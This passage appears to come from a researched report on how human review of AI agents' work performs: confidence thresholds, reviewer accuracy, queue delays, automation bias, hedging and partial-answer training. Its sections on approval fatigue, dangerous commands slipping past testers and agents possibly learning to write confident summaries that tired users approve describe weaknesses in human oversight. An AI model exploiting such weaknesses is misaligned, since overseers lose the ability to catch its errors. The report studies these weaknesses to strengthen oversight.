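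More test cases would reduce the problem. With four times as many, a margin of 2.5 points might be enough, so an 85% target would require 87.5%. Sonnet 5 exceeded that on the second half when it sent 41.6% of cases to people.

### How much reviewed work was already right

Chatrath and colleagues report each system's accuracy on all cases and on the half where it was most confident. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two halves, so Sonnet 5's accuracy on the less confident half is 2 × 72.5% − 83.7%, or about 61%.

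| System | Right overall | Right, more confident half | Right, less confident half (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 83.7% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 79.2% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 83.1% | 68% |

If an operator sent the half of cases where Opus 5 was least confident to clinicians who made no mistakes, the clinicians would agree with Opus 5 about two-thirds of the time. Across all 16 systems, this agreement rate ranges from 53% to 69%.

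The thresholds for the 76% target sent fewer than half of these systems' cases to people, so errors made up a larger share of the cases sent. The next table applies the same kind of arithmetic to the second half. The number of right verdicts overall is calculated from the results for each type of verdict, and the number among accepted cases is calculated from the combined reliability. The paper doesn't include the calculated figures in either table.

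| Of 375 cases | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to people | 84 | 111 | 147 |
| of which already right | 44 (52%) | 61 (55%) | 82 (56%) |
| of which wrong | 40 | 50 | 65 |
| Wrong but accepted without review | 52 | 43 | 50 |

All three signals did better than chance. Of the 111 Sonnet 5 verdicts sent to review, 61 were correct, compared with about 83 if the cases had been picked at random. Still, a little over a fifth of Sonnet 5's correct verdicts were sent to review, as were almost a third of GPT-5.4's. Depending on the system, reviewers saw between 43% and 57% of the errors, and the rest passed without review because their confidence was high enough.

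If reviewers reached the right verdict 90% of the time, review would raise the number of right verdicts among Sonnet 5's 111 cases from 61 to about 100. That is just under three reviews for each additional right verdict, and the ratio is similar for the other two systems. Reviewers who never changed a right verdict to a wrong one would have to correct about 78% of the wrong verdicts to reach that 90%. If they approved whatever the agent had written, reliability would stay at the agent's 75%.

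### What the result depends on

All of these figures assume that human reviewers have the same 90% success rate on every case the systems sent on, but no clinician reviewed those cases. The cases on which an agent is least confident may also be harder than average for people, which would make that rate too high.

Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with other success rates to show how much this matters. The table gives the share of cases sent to people, averaged over all 16 systems and 31 targets up to 85%.

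| Reviewers are right on | Average share sent to people |
|---|---|
| 80% of cases | 76% |
| 85% of cases | 65% |
| 90% of cases | 53% |
| 95% of cases | 45% |
| 100% of cases | 39% |

Less reliable reviewers have to review more cases, because each review improves reliability less. When reviewers were 80% accurate, nine of the 16 systems had to send every case to them to reach a reliability target of only 76%. An operator would therefore learn at least as much from measuring reviewers' accuracy as from comparing two similar models.

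A simpler way to judge the assumption is to find the lowest reviewer success rate at which a chosen threshold still meets the target. For Sonnet 5 at the 76% target, reviewers need to be right on only 68% of the cases they receive. The minimum is 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna, where reviewers can be wrong on at most 11% of cases.

A stricter standard for success also requires more human review. In 22% of all runs, the agent made a serious mistake in reaching its verdict, even if the verdict was correct. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, the average share sent to people rose from 53% to 70%. An operator who needs an agent's reasoning to be sound, as in an audit that others may challenge, should plan for the higher figure.

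The study covers a single workflow, in which confidence wasn't the only useful signal. The researchers tried a rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to people and applied the confidence threshold only to yes and no. They expected this to waste reviewers' time, but on average it required slightly less review than applying the threshold to every verdict (49% compared with 53%). Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time, while yes and no were right 76% of the time. The researchers warn that this pattern may not hold elsewhere, since it depends on which kind of verdict is unreliable. But an operator can look for similar patterns in past cases and use them alongside the agent's confidence.

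### Other measurements of agents' confidence

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web browsing and other tools, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

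The customer-service result comes from only 26 tasks, because Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 with errors such as wrong reference answers. Removing those tasks made the agents look better calibrated, since an agent that confidently gives the right answer seems overconfident when the answer key is wrong. An operator who chooses a threshold from badly labelled cases would also see more overconfidence than there is, and might send too much work to people.

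The confidence signal can also come from another model. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) scores an agent's tool calls with the probabilities a second model assigns to them, which helps when probabilities from the agent's own model aren't available. The last column of the table is calculated the same way as for the clinical audits.

| Test set | AUROC | Right overall | Right, more confident half | Right, less confident half |
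|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, tool calls | 0.60 | 69% | 74% | 64% |
| xLAM, tool calls | 0.71 | 37% | 52% | 21% |
| tau2, whole service tasks | 0.68 | 77% | 87% | 68% |
| NESTFUL, planted errors | 0.79 | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| xLAM, planted errors | 0.89 | 54% | 84% | 24% |

The two highest AUROC values come from tests where researchers deliberately corrupted one call. Without planted errors, the values are between 0.60 and 0.71, close to those in the clinical audits. Planted errors may be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes, so even if a signal performs well on them, people could end up reviewing far more correct work in practice. On the BFCL calls and the service tasks, about two thirds of the lower-confidence half was correct.

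*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a more useful signal. Across 36 combinations of model and test, dropping the 10% of results with the lowest confidence scores raised the accuracy of the rest by 4.8 percentage points on average. Only 28% of the dropped results were correct, so reviewers who received them would mostly see real errors. The lowest-scoring fifth contained half of all errors, but ranking results by the agents' stated confidence did almost as well, with 45% of errors in the lowest fifth. For comparison, Opus 5 sent 22% of its clinical cases to people, and these contained 43% of its errors.

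Confidence can be much less informative on open-ended work. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read another agent's analysis and estimated how the result would rank among repeated runs on the same data. The correlation between estimated and actual rank was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they contained none. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, regardless of the result. A threshold on these estimates would select work for human review almost at random, and it would be least reliable on data without a real effect, where review is most needed.

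Published escalation rates from agents in everyday use are hard to find. A small test in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) shows why such a rate is of little use without the error rate on the cases that aren't escalated. An agent investigated 60 possible frauds and was right on 39 (65%). The researchers then devised a rule that sent a case to a person mainly when the agent disagreed with a clear score from a simpler statistical model. The rule escalated only two cases (3.3%), and the agent had been wrong on both. But it was also wrong on 19 of the remaining 58, so its accuracy on those cases was still only 67%.

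## Can human reviewers carry the load?

Human reviewers can handle only a limited amount of work, and they miss more errors than many plans for human oversight assume. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught only 14% of the dangerous commands among a coding agent's requests. Review also adds long delays when the reviewer is nearly always busy. People are more useful where they know something that the agent and its automatic checks don't.

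### How a reviewer's mistakes change the rule

The escalation rule described earlier assumes that the reviewer is always right. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, drops that assumption. Let *q* be the chance that an output is right, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the share of reviewed outputs that are still wrong afterwards. Accepting an output without review costs (1 − *q*) × *L* on average, while reviewing it costs *c* + *r* × *L*. Review is therefore cheaper when

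*q* < 1 − *r* − *c* / *L*

Suppose a review costs $2 and an error costs $40. A perfect reviewer should check every output whose chance of being right is below 0.95. A reviewer who leaves 5% of reviewed outputs wrong should check only those below 0.90. For an output that is 92% likely to be right, accepting it without review costs $3.20 on average and a perfect review costs $2. Using the weaker reviewer costs $4 on average, because the remaining errors add $2.

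Weaker reviewers therefore justify less review. The clinical audits showed the opposite because they had a fixed reliability target, whereas Lonkar's rule minimises total cost and sets no minimum reliability. If the resulting reliability is too low, the operator needs better reviewers or a better agent.

The rule treats *r* as the same for every output, which is unrealistic for a reviewer who approves nearly everything. Such a reviewer leaves few errors when the agent is nearly always right and many when it is often wrong. It is more natural to describe the reviewer by *k*, the share of wrong outputs that he or she catches and corrects. If the reviewer never spoils a right output, review saves *k* × (1 − *q*) × *L* on average, so it pays when

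*q* < 1 − *c* / (*k* × *L*)

The table applies this version to the same costs.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Review pays if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 14% | 64% |
| 5% | never |

A reviewer who catches one error in twenty isn't worth paying here, even if every output is wrong. But if an error costs 10,000 times as much as a review, even this reviewer should see every output that is less than 99.8% likely to be right. An operator can therefore justify weak review for commands that might delete a company's data, but not for routine refunds.

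### Waiting for a reviewer

Lonkar notes that the rule also leaves out the time cases spend waiting. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in turn. The reviewer clears 20 cases an hour on average, but reviews vary randomly in length. The average time from flag to decision is then 1 / (20 − cases flagged per hour) hours.

| Cases flagged per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision |
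|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | grows without limit |

If an agent handles 100 cases an hour and the operator makes the threshold slightly stricter, so that it flags 19 cases instead of 18, the average delay for flagged cases doubles. At 19 cases an hour the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, and because cases arrive in bunches, there are few gaps in which to clear the backlog.

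A second reviewer working from the same queue would cut the average from an hour to just under four minutes, although each would be idle more than half the time. A manager who looks only at the average workload would conclude that one person is enough for 19 cases an hour. Jarmak observes that reviewers in large software organisations were already short of time before agents began to propose changes. Lonkar suggests limiting the share of cases or the hours of review to what staff can handle, and choosing a threshold that stays within that limit.

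A long queue also gives the reviewer a reason to hurry. Cutting 30 seconds from each three-minute review raises capacity to 24 cases an hour, and the average delay at 19 cases an hour falls from an hour to 12 minutes. Measuring delay alone won't reveal whether the reviewer misses more errors as a result.

### How often people catch an agent's errors

Anthropic tested how well people review Claude Code's commands when auto mode is off and the agent asks for permission. Testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session the software swapped one permission prompt for a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automatic check blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

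The automatic check caught nearly all the dangerous commands that the testers caught. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had been as good at catching these 116 as the rest, they would have caught about 16, so some commands seem to have been harder for both people and software to catch.

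Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through quickly, which could explain some of the drop.

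Anthropic used these results to support its own product decision, and the testers weren't working on projects they cared about. Developers might look harder at a command that could delete their own files. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

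Data on everyday use are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate can be sensible. Many users also avoid the prompts altogether, which is more revealing. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom.

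The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and describe what the agent intends to do in terms a user can judge. A rejection may only mean that the user has changed their mind, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. But it shows that people who approve nearly every command still engage with some of the agent's requests.

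People also miss errors when they watch the agent work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants supervised an agent operating a computer. On the three tasks, the person and agent together produced a wrong result in 1 of 9, 5 of 10 and 10 of 12 attempts. In one task, the agent assumed that the user didn't live in Washington. Only two participants noticed, one because the software asked and the other because they happened to be watching then. Many participants checked the final result rather than the record of steps, so they could easily miss an assumption that left no visible mark on the result.

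Expert reviewers do better, at least with large errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Their agreement scores separated correct ratings from planted errors with an AUROC of 0.77, about the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues found for language models' confidence signals. The tasks differ, but these results don't suggest that people are much better at telling correct output from incorrect output than the signal that selected the case for review.

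Reviewers also miss many errors when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which reviewers read scientific papers containing planted or known major errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors out of nine, and short training courses helped only modestly. To reach the 90% success rate assumed for them in the clinical audits, reviewers would have to correct about 78% of Sonnet 5's errors. A clinician who works through the patient's record again may manage that, but one who only reads the agent's explanation probably won't.

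### When careful review stops paying

Thorough review takes the same time whether or not an output contains an error, so it becomes harder to justify as the agent improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates this for a reviewer checking drafts of financial statements. Looking up one line takes three minutes, and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking all nine lines of a draft takes 27 minutes, which is 4.5% of ten hours, so full checking saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. At 1%, it takes 27 minutes per draft and prevents an average loss of six minutes.

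The reviewers in its experiment were copies of an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. They caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. They checked more when told that errors were more common, though not in the way the paper's theory predicted. A person who behaved similarly would skim a reliable agent's work, which would save time overall but let most of the remaining errors through.

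It is less clear how strongly human reviewers react to rarer errors. Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each session, so its experiment can't show whether people would have caught more if such commands had been common. The fall in detection during longer sessions could be due to tiredness, boredom or a growing belief that every prompt is safe.

### Following wrong advice

Seeing an AI's answer can also lead people into error. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this at the University of Pennsylvania with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that was set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. Without the chatbot, participants got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With access to it, they got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

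The fall below 45.8% shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave use a stronger term, "cognitive surrender", for adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning about the problem. Participants with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

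Two further experiments varied the time available and the reward for accuracy. The table shows how often participants who had consulted the chatbot followed its answer.

| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
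| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Time pressure made participants worse at the puzzles but hardly changed how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers. Without the chatbot, those with 30 seconds got 32.6% right, compared with 46.9% for those with no limit. When participants were paid for right answers and told immediately how they had done, they rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers instead of 20.0%. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective.

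These percentages aren't estimates of how many errors a professional reviewer would approve, because participants chose when to consult the chatbot, probably on puzzles they found hard, and the puzzles were chosen for their tempting wrong answers. Following the chatbot was reasonable overall, since participants with access got about 51% correct across its right and wrong answers, slightly more than those without. But a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, and when the chatbot was wrong, access to it made people less accurate.

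Immediate feedback is also rare at work. A clerk who approves a wrong refund may never hear about it, so operators would have to provide feedback by checking a sample of decisions. Reviewers should be able to say when they can't tell whether an output is right, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to do so, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy.

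### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agent design undermines the oversight it depends on, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in her 1983 paper on the ironies of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

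An agent's user has to pursue a goal, approve actions and foresee their consequences while the agent produces plans and records faster than anyone can read them. Most decisions are routine, so the user starts to approve them by habit. With less practice at the task itself, the user also loses the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop: if developers train agents on user approvals, tired users who approve quickly may teach the agent to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

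The argument combines fatigue, which a break may cure, with a lasting loss of skill. The evidence for fatigue is stronger. On lasting loss, Shaw and Nave cite work by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on doctors who used AI during endoscopy (examining the inside of the body with a camera) and whose unaided performance then declined. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI on maths problems retained less knowledge, a decline not seen with calculators and spreadsheets. In both cases people had AI help with the task itself. Someone who reviews an agent's work may lose skill for the same reason, but these studies don't separate the effect of reviewing from that of no longer doing the work. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility without measuring it.

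They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. Claude Code's usage data suggest that people do adapt, but partly by turning off the approval prompts. Another objection is that better explanations and records would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help but point out that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. And a tired reviewer may not read them.

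Their remedies fall into six groups.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction | Reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent submits a batch of related changes for one review |
| Monitoring | The operator plants known errors and counts how many reviewers catch |
| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
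| Role design | Reviewers gain nothing from approving an output |

Mitchell and colleagues draw these suggestions from research on automation and interface design, and don't test them together. The experiment with rewards and feedback offers some support for changing reviewers' incentives. The high rejection rate for plans is at least consistent with the idea of asking people to make fewer, larger decisions.

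Friction makes decisions slower. Suppose 14 cases an hour reach a reviewer who needs three minutes for each. By the queue formula, a decision takes ten minutes on average, including the wait. Adding one minute of careful thought to every review cuts capacity from 20 to 15 cases an hour and raises the average to an hour. The operator then has to flag fewer cases or hire another reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

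Planting errors is especially useful because it measures *k*, which the review rule uses. The estimate is rough unless the operator plants many errors. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors has a true catch rate between about 67% and 89%. Real mistakes may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

### Where review has helped

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) records who introduced and who caught each error in three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. In the first and third, 18% of all corrections came from the person catching another member's error, about the same share as for the lead agent. In the second, the person's share was 8% and the lead agent's was 25%. These counts include only errors that somebody noticed, so they don't show how many everyone missed.

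The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense and rarely had to make the repair. This is a better use of a reviewer than approving commands, because the person contributes knowledge that the automatic checks lack and spends little time on each correction. The person also introduced some errors, mostly slips, misread status information and inaccurate estimates.

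People can also find errors in cases that the software didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. An AI system flags possible payment errors, and reviewers try to correct them. The table shows how many jurisdictions meet the payment-error target, depending on how many of the real errors flagged by the AI are corrected by reviewers.

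| Flagged errors corrected | Review of AI flags only | AI flags plus ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

In the simulation, perfect reviewers who see only flagged cases bring 21 jurisdictions to the target, while weaker reviewers who also see ordinary cases bring 24. The detection and correction rates are assumed, so the exact numbers mean little for other work. But reviewing only flagged cases has the same weakness for agents with a confidence threshold, because their most confident errors never reach a reviewer. Sending reviewers a small random sample of unflagged cases would catch some of those errors and let the operator estimate how many the threshold lets through.

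## Can the cost be reduced instead of moved?

Some methods let a model keep more correct answers at the same error rate, but many reported drops in hallucination only reflect more refusals. Training a model to check its own facts shows the clearest gain. In three close comparisons, it kept about 3 to 6 percentage points more correct answers than ordinary refusal training. Hedging, partial answers and searching can also save correct work that a threshold would discard, but readers or tools must then do some of the checking.

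### The same error rate, more correct answers

A developer who raises a confidence threshold can truthfully report fewer hallucinations, even though the system is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The change only moves the system along its existing trade-off between avoiding errors and giving correct answers. A method improves that trade-off only if it keeps more correct answers at an error rate the old system could already reach.

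Suppose an agent gets 65 of 100 refund requests right and 5 wrong, and holds back the rest. A new version gets 60 right and 3 wrong. Errors have fallen by 40%, but a stricter threshold could also reduce the old version's errors. The new version is better only if the old one, with a threshold strict enough to leave 3 errors, would get fewer than 60 right.

Yona and colleagues therefore ask developers to compare methods by how many correct answers each keeps at a fixed error rate. They want the comparison to cover the full range of error rates, because a method that keeps more correct answers than another at 5% may keep fewer at 1%. They also ask developers to test the changed model on other tasks, such as reasoning, coding and creative writing, and to count any decline against the method. A factual benchmark would not show that a model had become worse at coding.

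Few papers publish whole curves. Mohamadi and colleagues compared two methods at nearly the same error rate and found that a model trained to abstain kept far more correct answers than a confidence threshold did. When the error rates differ, a rough comparison is still possible. An operator could reach any error rate between those of the original model and its cautious version by randomly splitting questions between them. A new method that keeps fewer correct answers than this mixture at the same error rate is not an improvement.

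### Hedging that matches the model's doubt

Yona and colleagues call a model's uncertainty faithful if the doubt it expresses matches how often it would contradict itself. To measure this, researchers ask the same question several more times. The model's confidence in its first answer is one minus the share of new answers that contradict it. Another language model then estimates how likely a reader would think the answer is, judging only by the wording. The faithfulness of a response is

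1 − average gap between the confidence its wording conveys and the model's own confidence

If 4 of 10 further answers contradict the first, the model's confidence is 0.6. An answer worded as a certainty then has a gap of 0.4, so its faithfulness is 0.6, while an answer that a reader would take as 60% likely has a faithfulness of 1. By this standard, DeepSeek-V3 should have expressed a lot of doubt about Kalai's birthday, because it gave three different dates.

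Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.6 in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. With a threshold of 0.7, the model would withhold them all. If it hedged instead, the reader would get all 100 and could check them. Assume that finding an answer from scratch takes five minutes and checking a suggested one takes two. If the model abstains, the reader needs 500 minutes to find all the answers. If it hedges, the reader needs 200 minutes to check the suggestions and another 200 to replace the 40 wrong ones, which saves 100 minutes. A suggestion with probability *p* of being right saves time on average only if checking it takes less than *p* times as long as finding the answer. If each check took four minutes, the reader would do better to ignore the suggestions.

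Hedging also lets each reader choose how likely an answer must be to be right before they use it. Someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one should use an answer that is 60% likely to be right, but someone who loses nine times as much should check it first. A system that withholds answers has to apply one threshold to both. Hedging gives the first reader more usable answers without adding any checking.

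### How well models hedge now

Scores for faithful hedging average over all confidence levels, so a model can't do well just by being confident most of the time. According to Yona and colleagues, current leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence.

Scores at the lower end of that scale can be misleading. The formula gives 0.5 to a model that always sounds certain, but it would give 0.75 to one that attached a 50% hedge to every answer. That model would score higher than the leading models even though its hedges would be useless to a reader. A score in this range is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also show that the hedges vary with confidence.

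The newest results use a revised score, so they can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, measured 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even with prompts designed to improve their hedging. They then trained small open models to state a confidence for each sentence. The reward was higher when the stated confidence matched the model's consistency over repeated answers, and good responses counted for more when the model also correctly judged how well its numbers matched. A second model turned the numbers into phrases.

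This training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83 without making either less accurate. The method worked about equally well at low and high confidence, which would not happen if the models hedged every answer to the same degree. Training on one set of factual questions also improved hedging on mathematics and other tasks. This is good evidence that developers can teach the skill, although putting the hedges into words takes an extra model call for each response.

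Models hedge less informatively when they choose their own words. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, calculated the average confidence behind each hedging phrase for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. GPT-5's confidence differed from the average for its phrase by 11 percentage points when the average came from the same set of questions, and by 26 points when it came from a different set. So a reader who learns what "probably" means on history questions may misread it on medical ones.

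Most models seemed to rank the phrases in a similar order across tasks, but this was partly because sentences without a hedge usually ranked in the same place. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can probably take a hedged sentence as more doubtful than a plain one, but not learn much from whether the hedge is "probably" or "I think". Choosing the phrase based on a number, as Liu and colleagues do, avoids some of this confusion.

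### Do users want hedges, and do hedges remove errors?

If users rate decisive answers more highly, developers who train on those ratings will train models not to hedge. Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be limited to one date or line of code, which makes hedging less intrusive but doesn't settle what users prefer. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, raters preferred the team's hedged responses to those from an earlier hedging method at least 95% of the time on naturalness, helpfulness and two other criteria. This shows that wording matters, but because both options were hedged, it doesn't show that raters would choose a hedged answer over a decisive one.

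Users may also benefit from hedges they dislike. Liu and Cohan cite several studies in which verbal hedges helped people judge a model's credibility and improved the combined accuracy of people and AI. Operators testing whether hedging works should therefore measure users' decisions as well as their ratings.

The second objection is that a wrong answer is still wrong when the model hedges it. If a hedged wrong date no longer counts as a hallucination, a model can lower its hallucination rate by hedging more, without changing which answers are right. The objection is correct about the output, since hedging alone gains nothing in a fixed-error comparison that counts hedged errors as errors. Any benefit has to come from how readers respond to the hedge, so a fair test would count the errors they act on and the time they spend checking.

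Hedging also can't flag errors that the model repeats consistently. If a model gives the same false date every time, its confidence is 1 and a faithful response states the date without hedging. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge will remove them.

### Drafts, dry runs and reversible steps

An agent can't express 60% confidence by making 60% of a payment. But an operator can change how confident the agent has to be before acting alone, by changing the cost of a mistake or of asking a person. If a clerk's review costs $5 and a wrong refund costs $50, the threshold under the escalation rule described earlier is 90%.

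Suppose the operator holds each refund for a day before paying it, and cancelling a wrong one costs $10 in total. If people catch every wrong refund in that time, the threshold falls to 50%, so the agent can decide many more requests alone. If they catch only half, an error costs $30 on average and the threshold is about 83%. Reversible steps can preserve correct work without increasing the harm from errors, but this depends on someone noticing the errors.

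Escalation is cheaper if the agent fills in the refund form and leaves the clerk only to review it and release the money. If this cuts the review from six minutes to two, its cost falls from $5 to about $1.70 and the threshold rises to about 97%. More cases then go to the clerk, though each takes less time. The benefit disappears if the clerk releases drafts without reading them, and the low catch rate of Anthropic's testers suggests that this is a serious risk.

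A dry run shows what an action would do without carrying it out. Some command-line programs, for example, can list the files they would delete. A preview could expose a misplaced edit of the kind Althoubi studied. But a program, model or person still has to compare the preview with what the user wanted, which takes time and can raise false alarms.

Coding agents have an easier option because they can work on a copy of the files. An agent that is unsure of an edit can try it there, run the tests and discard the copy if they fail, so it doesn't have to skip edits that may be right. An agent can't take back an email once someone has read it. The dollar figures here are illustrations, and measurements of how much correct work these designs save are hard to find.

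### Giving only the reliable part of an answer

Long answers are often partly right, so withholding the whole answer also withholds the correct parts. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) trained models to leave out the parts they would probably get wrong.

The researchers first had a model write several drafts for each training prompt and split them into fragments, such as single facts or steps in a calculation. An evaluator model with access to the correct answer marked the errors. In biographies, the researchers deleted each false fact. In mathematics, coding and medicine, where later steps often depend on earlier ones, they replaced everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here". They trained the model on these shortened answers. To make the model more cautious, they started from a draft with fewer correct fragments. For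 a question about Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint, the most cautious training answer contained only his date of death, while the least cautious also included his year of birth and feast day.

After a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters was trained this way on all four subjects, 87% of the fragments it gave were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary training. Its completeness, the number of correct fragments relative to the number a full answer needs, was 53% of the level after ordinary training. The earlier full text, *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), reports a completeness of 25%, which implies about 47% after ordinary training.

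These averages imply that, for every 100 fragments needed, ordinary training gave about 47 right and 45 wrong, while HALT gave 25 right and 4 wrong. HALT removed about nine tenths of the wrong fragments and nearly half of the right ones. The 36-point rise in correctness doesn't by itself show that the trade-off improved, because a stricter threshold also raises correctness.

Franzmeyer and colleagues compare methods by an F1 score, which is high only if both correctness and completeness are high. HALT's score was on average 4% higher than the comparison methods' scores. The table shows results for the 70-billion-parameter model, trained on each subject separately. Random trimming cuts fragments from the end of answers until the answers are, on average, as short as HALT's.

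| Subject | Ordinary training | Random trimming | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Medicine | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

HALT did clearly better than ordinary training only on biographies. In medicine, it did no better than cutting the ends off answers at random. These figures suggest that HALT improved the trade-off for lists of separate facts, but mostly gave up correct statements to reduce errors on the other subjects. They don't prove that it fails on those subjects, because two methods with equal F1 scores can still differ at a particular error rate. The coding result is less certain, because the evaluator misjudged about one line in seven.

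The check for damage to other abilities covered only the same four subjects, so it couldn't have detected damage to creative writing, for example. A judge model compared HALT's responses with the ordinary model's on 578 prompts and preferred HALT's in 51% of the cases where it had a preference. HALT won 66% of the comparisons on biographies but only 42% to 45% in the other subjects, where the judge may have missed the final answers.

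Counting fragments can also make a partial answer look more useful than it is. A list of 20 suppliers saves someone work even if five addresses are missing, but a calculation that stops before the result may not. An agent that stops halfway through a transfer could debit one account without crediting the other. Partial completion makes most sense for agents when each completed part is useful by itself.

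*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* also describes a variant in which the model keeps the doubtful parts and marks them as uncertain. Correctness improves about as much as with the standard version if the reader ignores the marked parts, and the answer is about as complete as after ordinary training if the reader uses them. This variant loses little correct work, but the reader has to check the marked parts.

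### Training a model to check its own facts

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to check their own answers, rather than only to refuse questions they had gotten wrong. The model answers a question, writes and answers a related one, and then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question agree, it replies, and if they conflict, it abstains.

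In one training example, the model is asked who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared. It first answers Eisenhower. It then asks itself who held office in the year the comic strip began, answers Truman, and abstains because the names differ. Truman is correct, so this example teaches the model to withhold a right answer it reached on the second attempt. The rule is cautious because when two answers conflict, the model can tell that one is wrong but not which.

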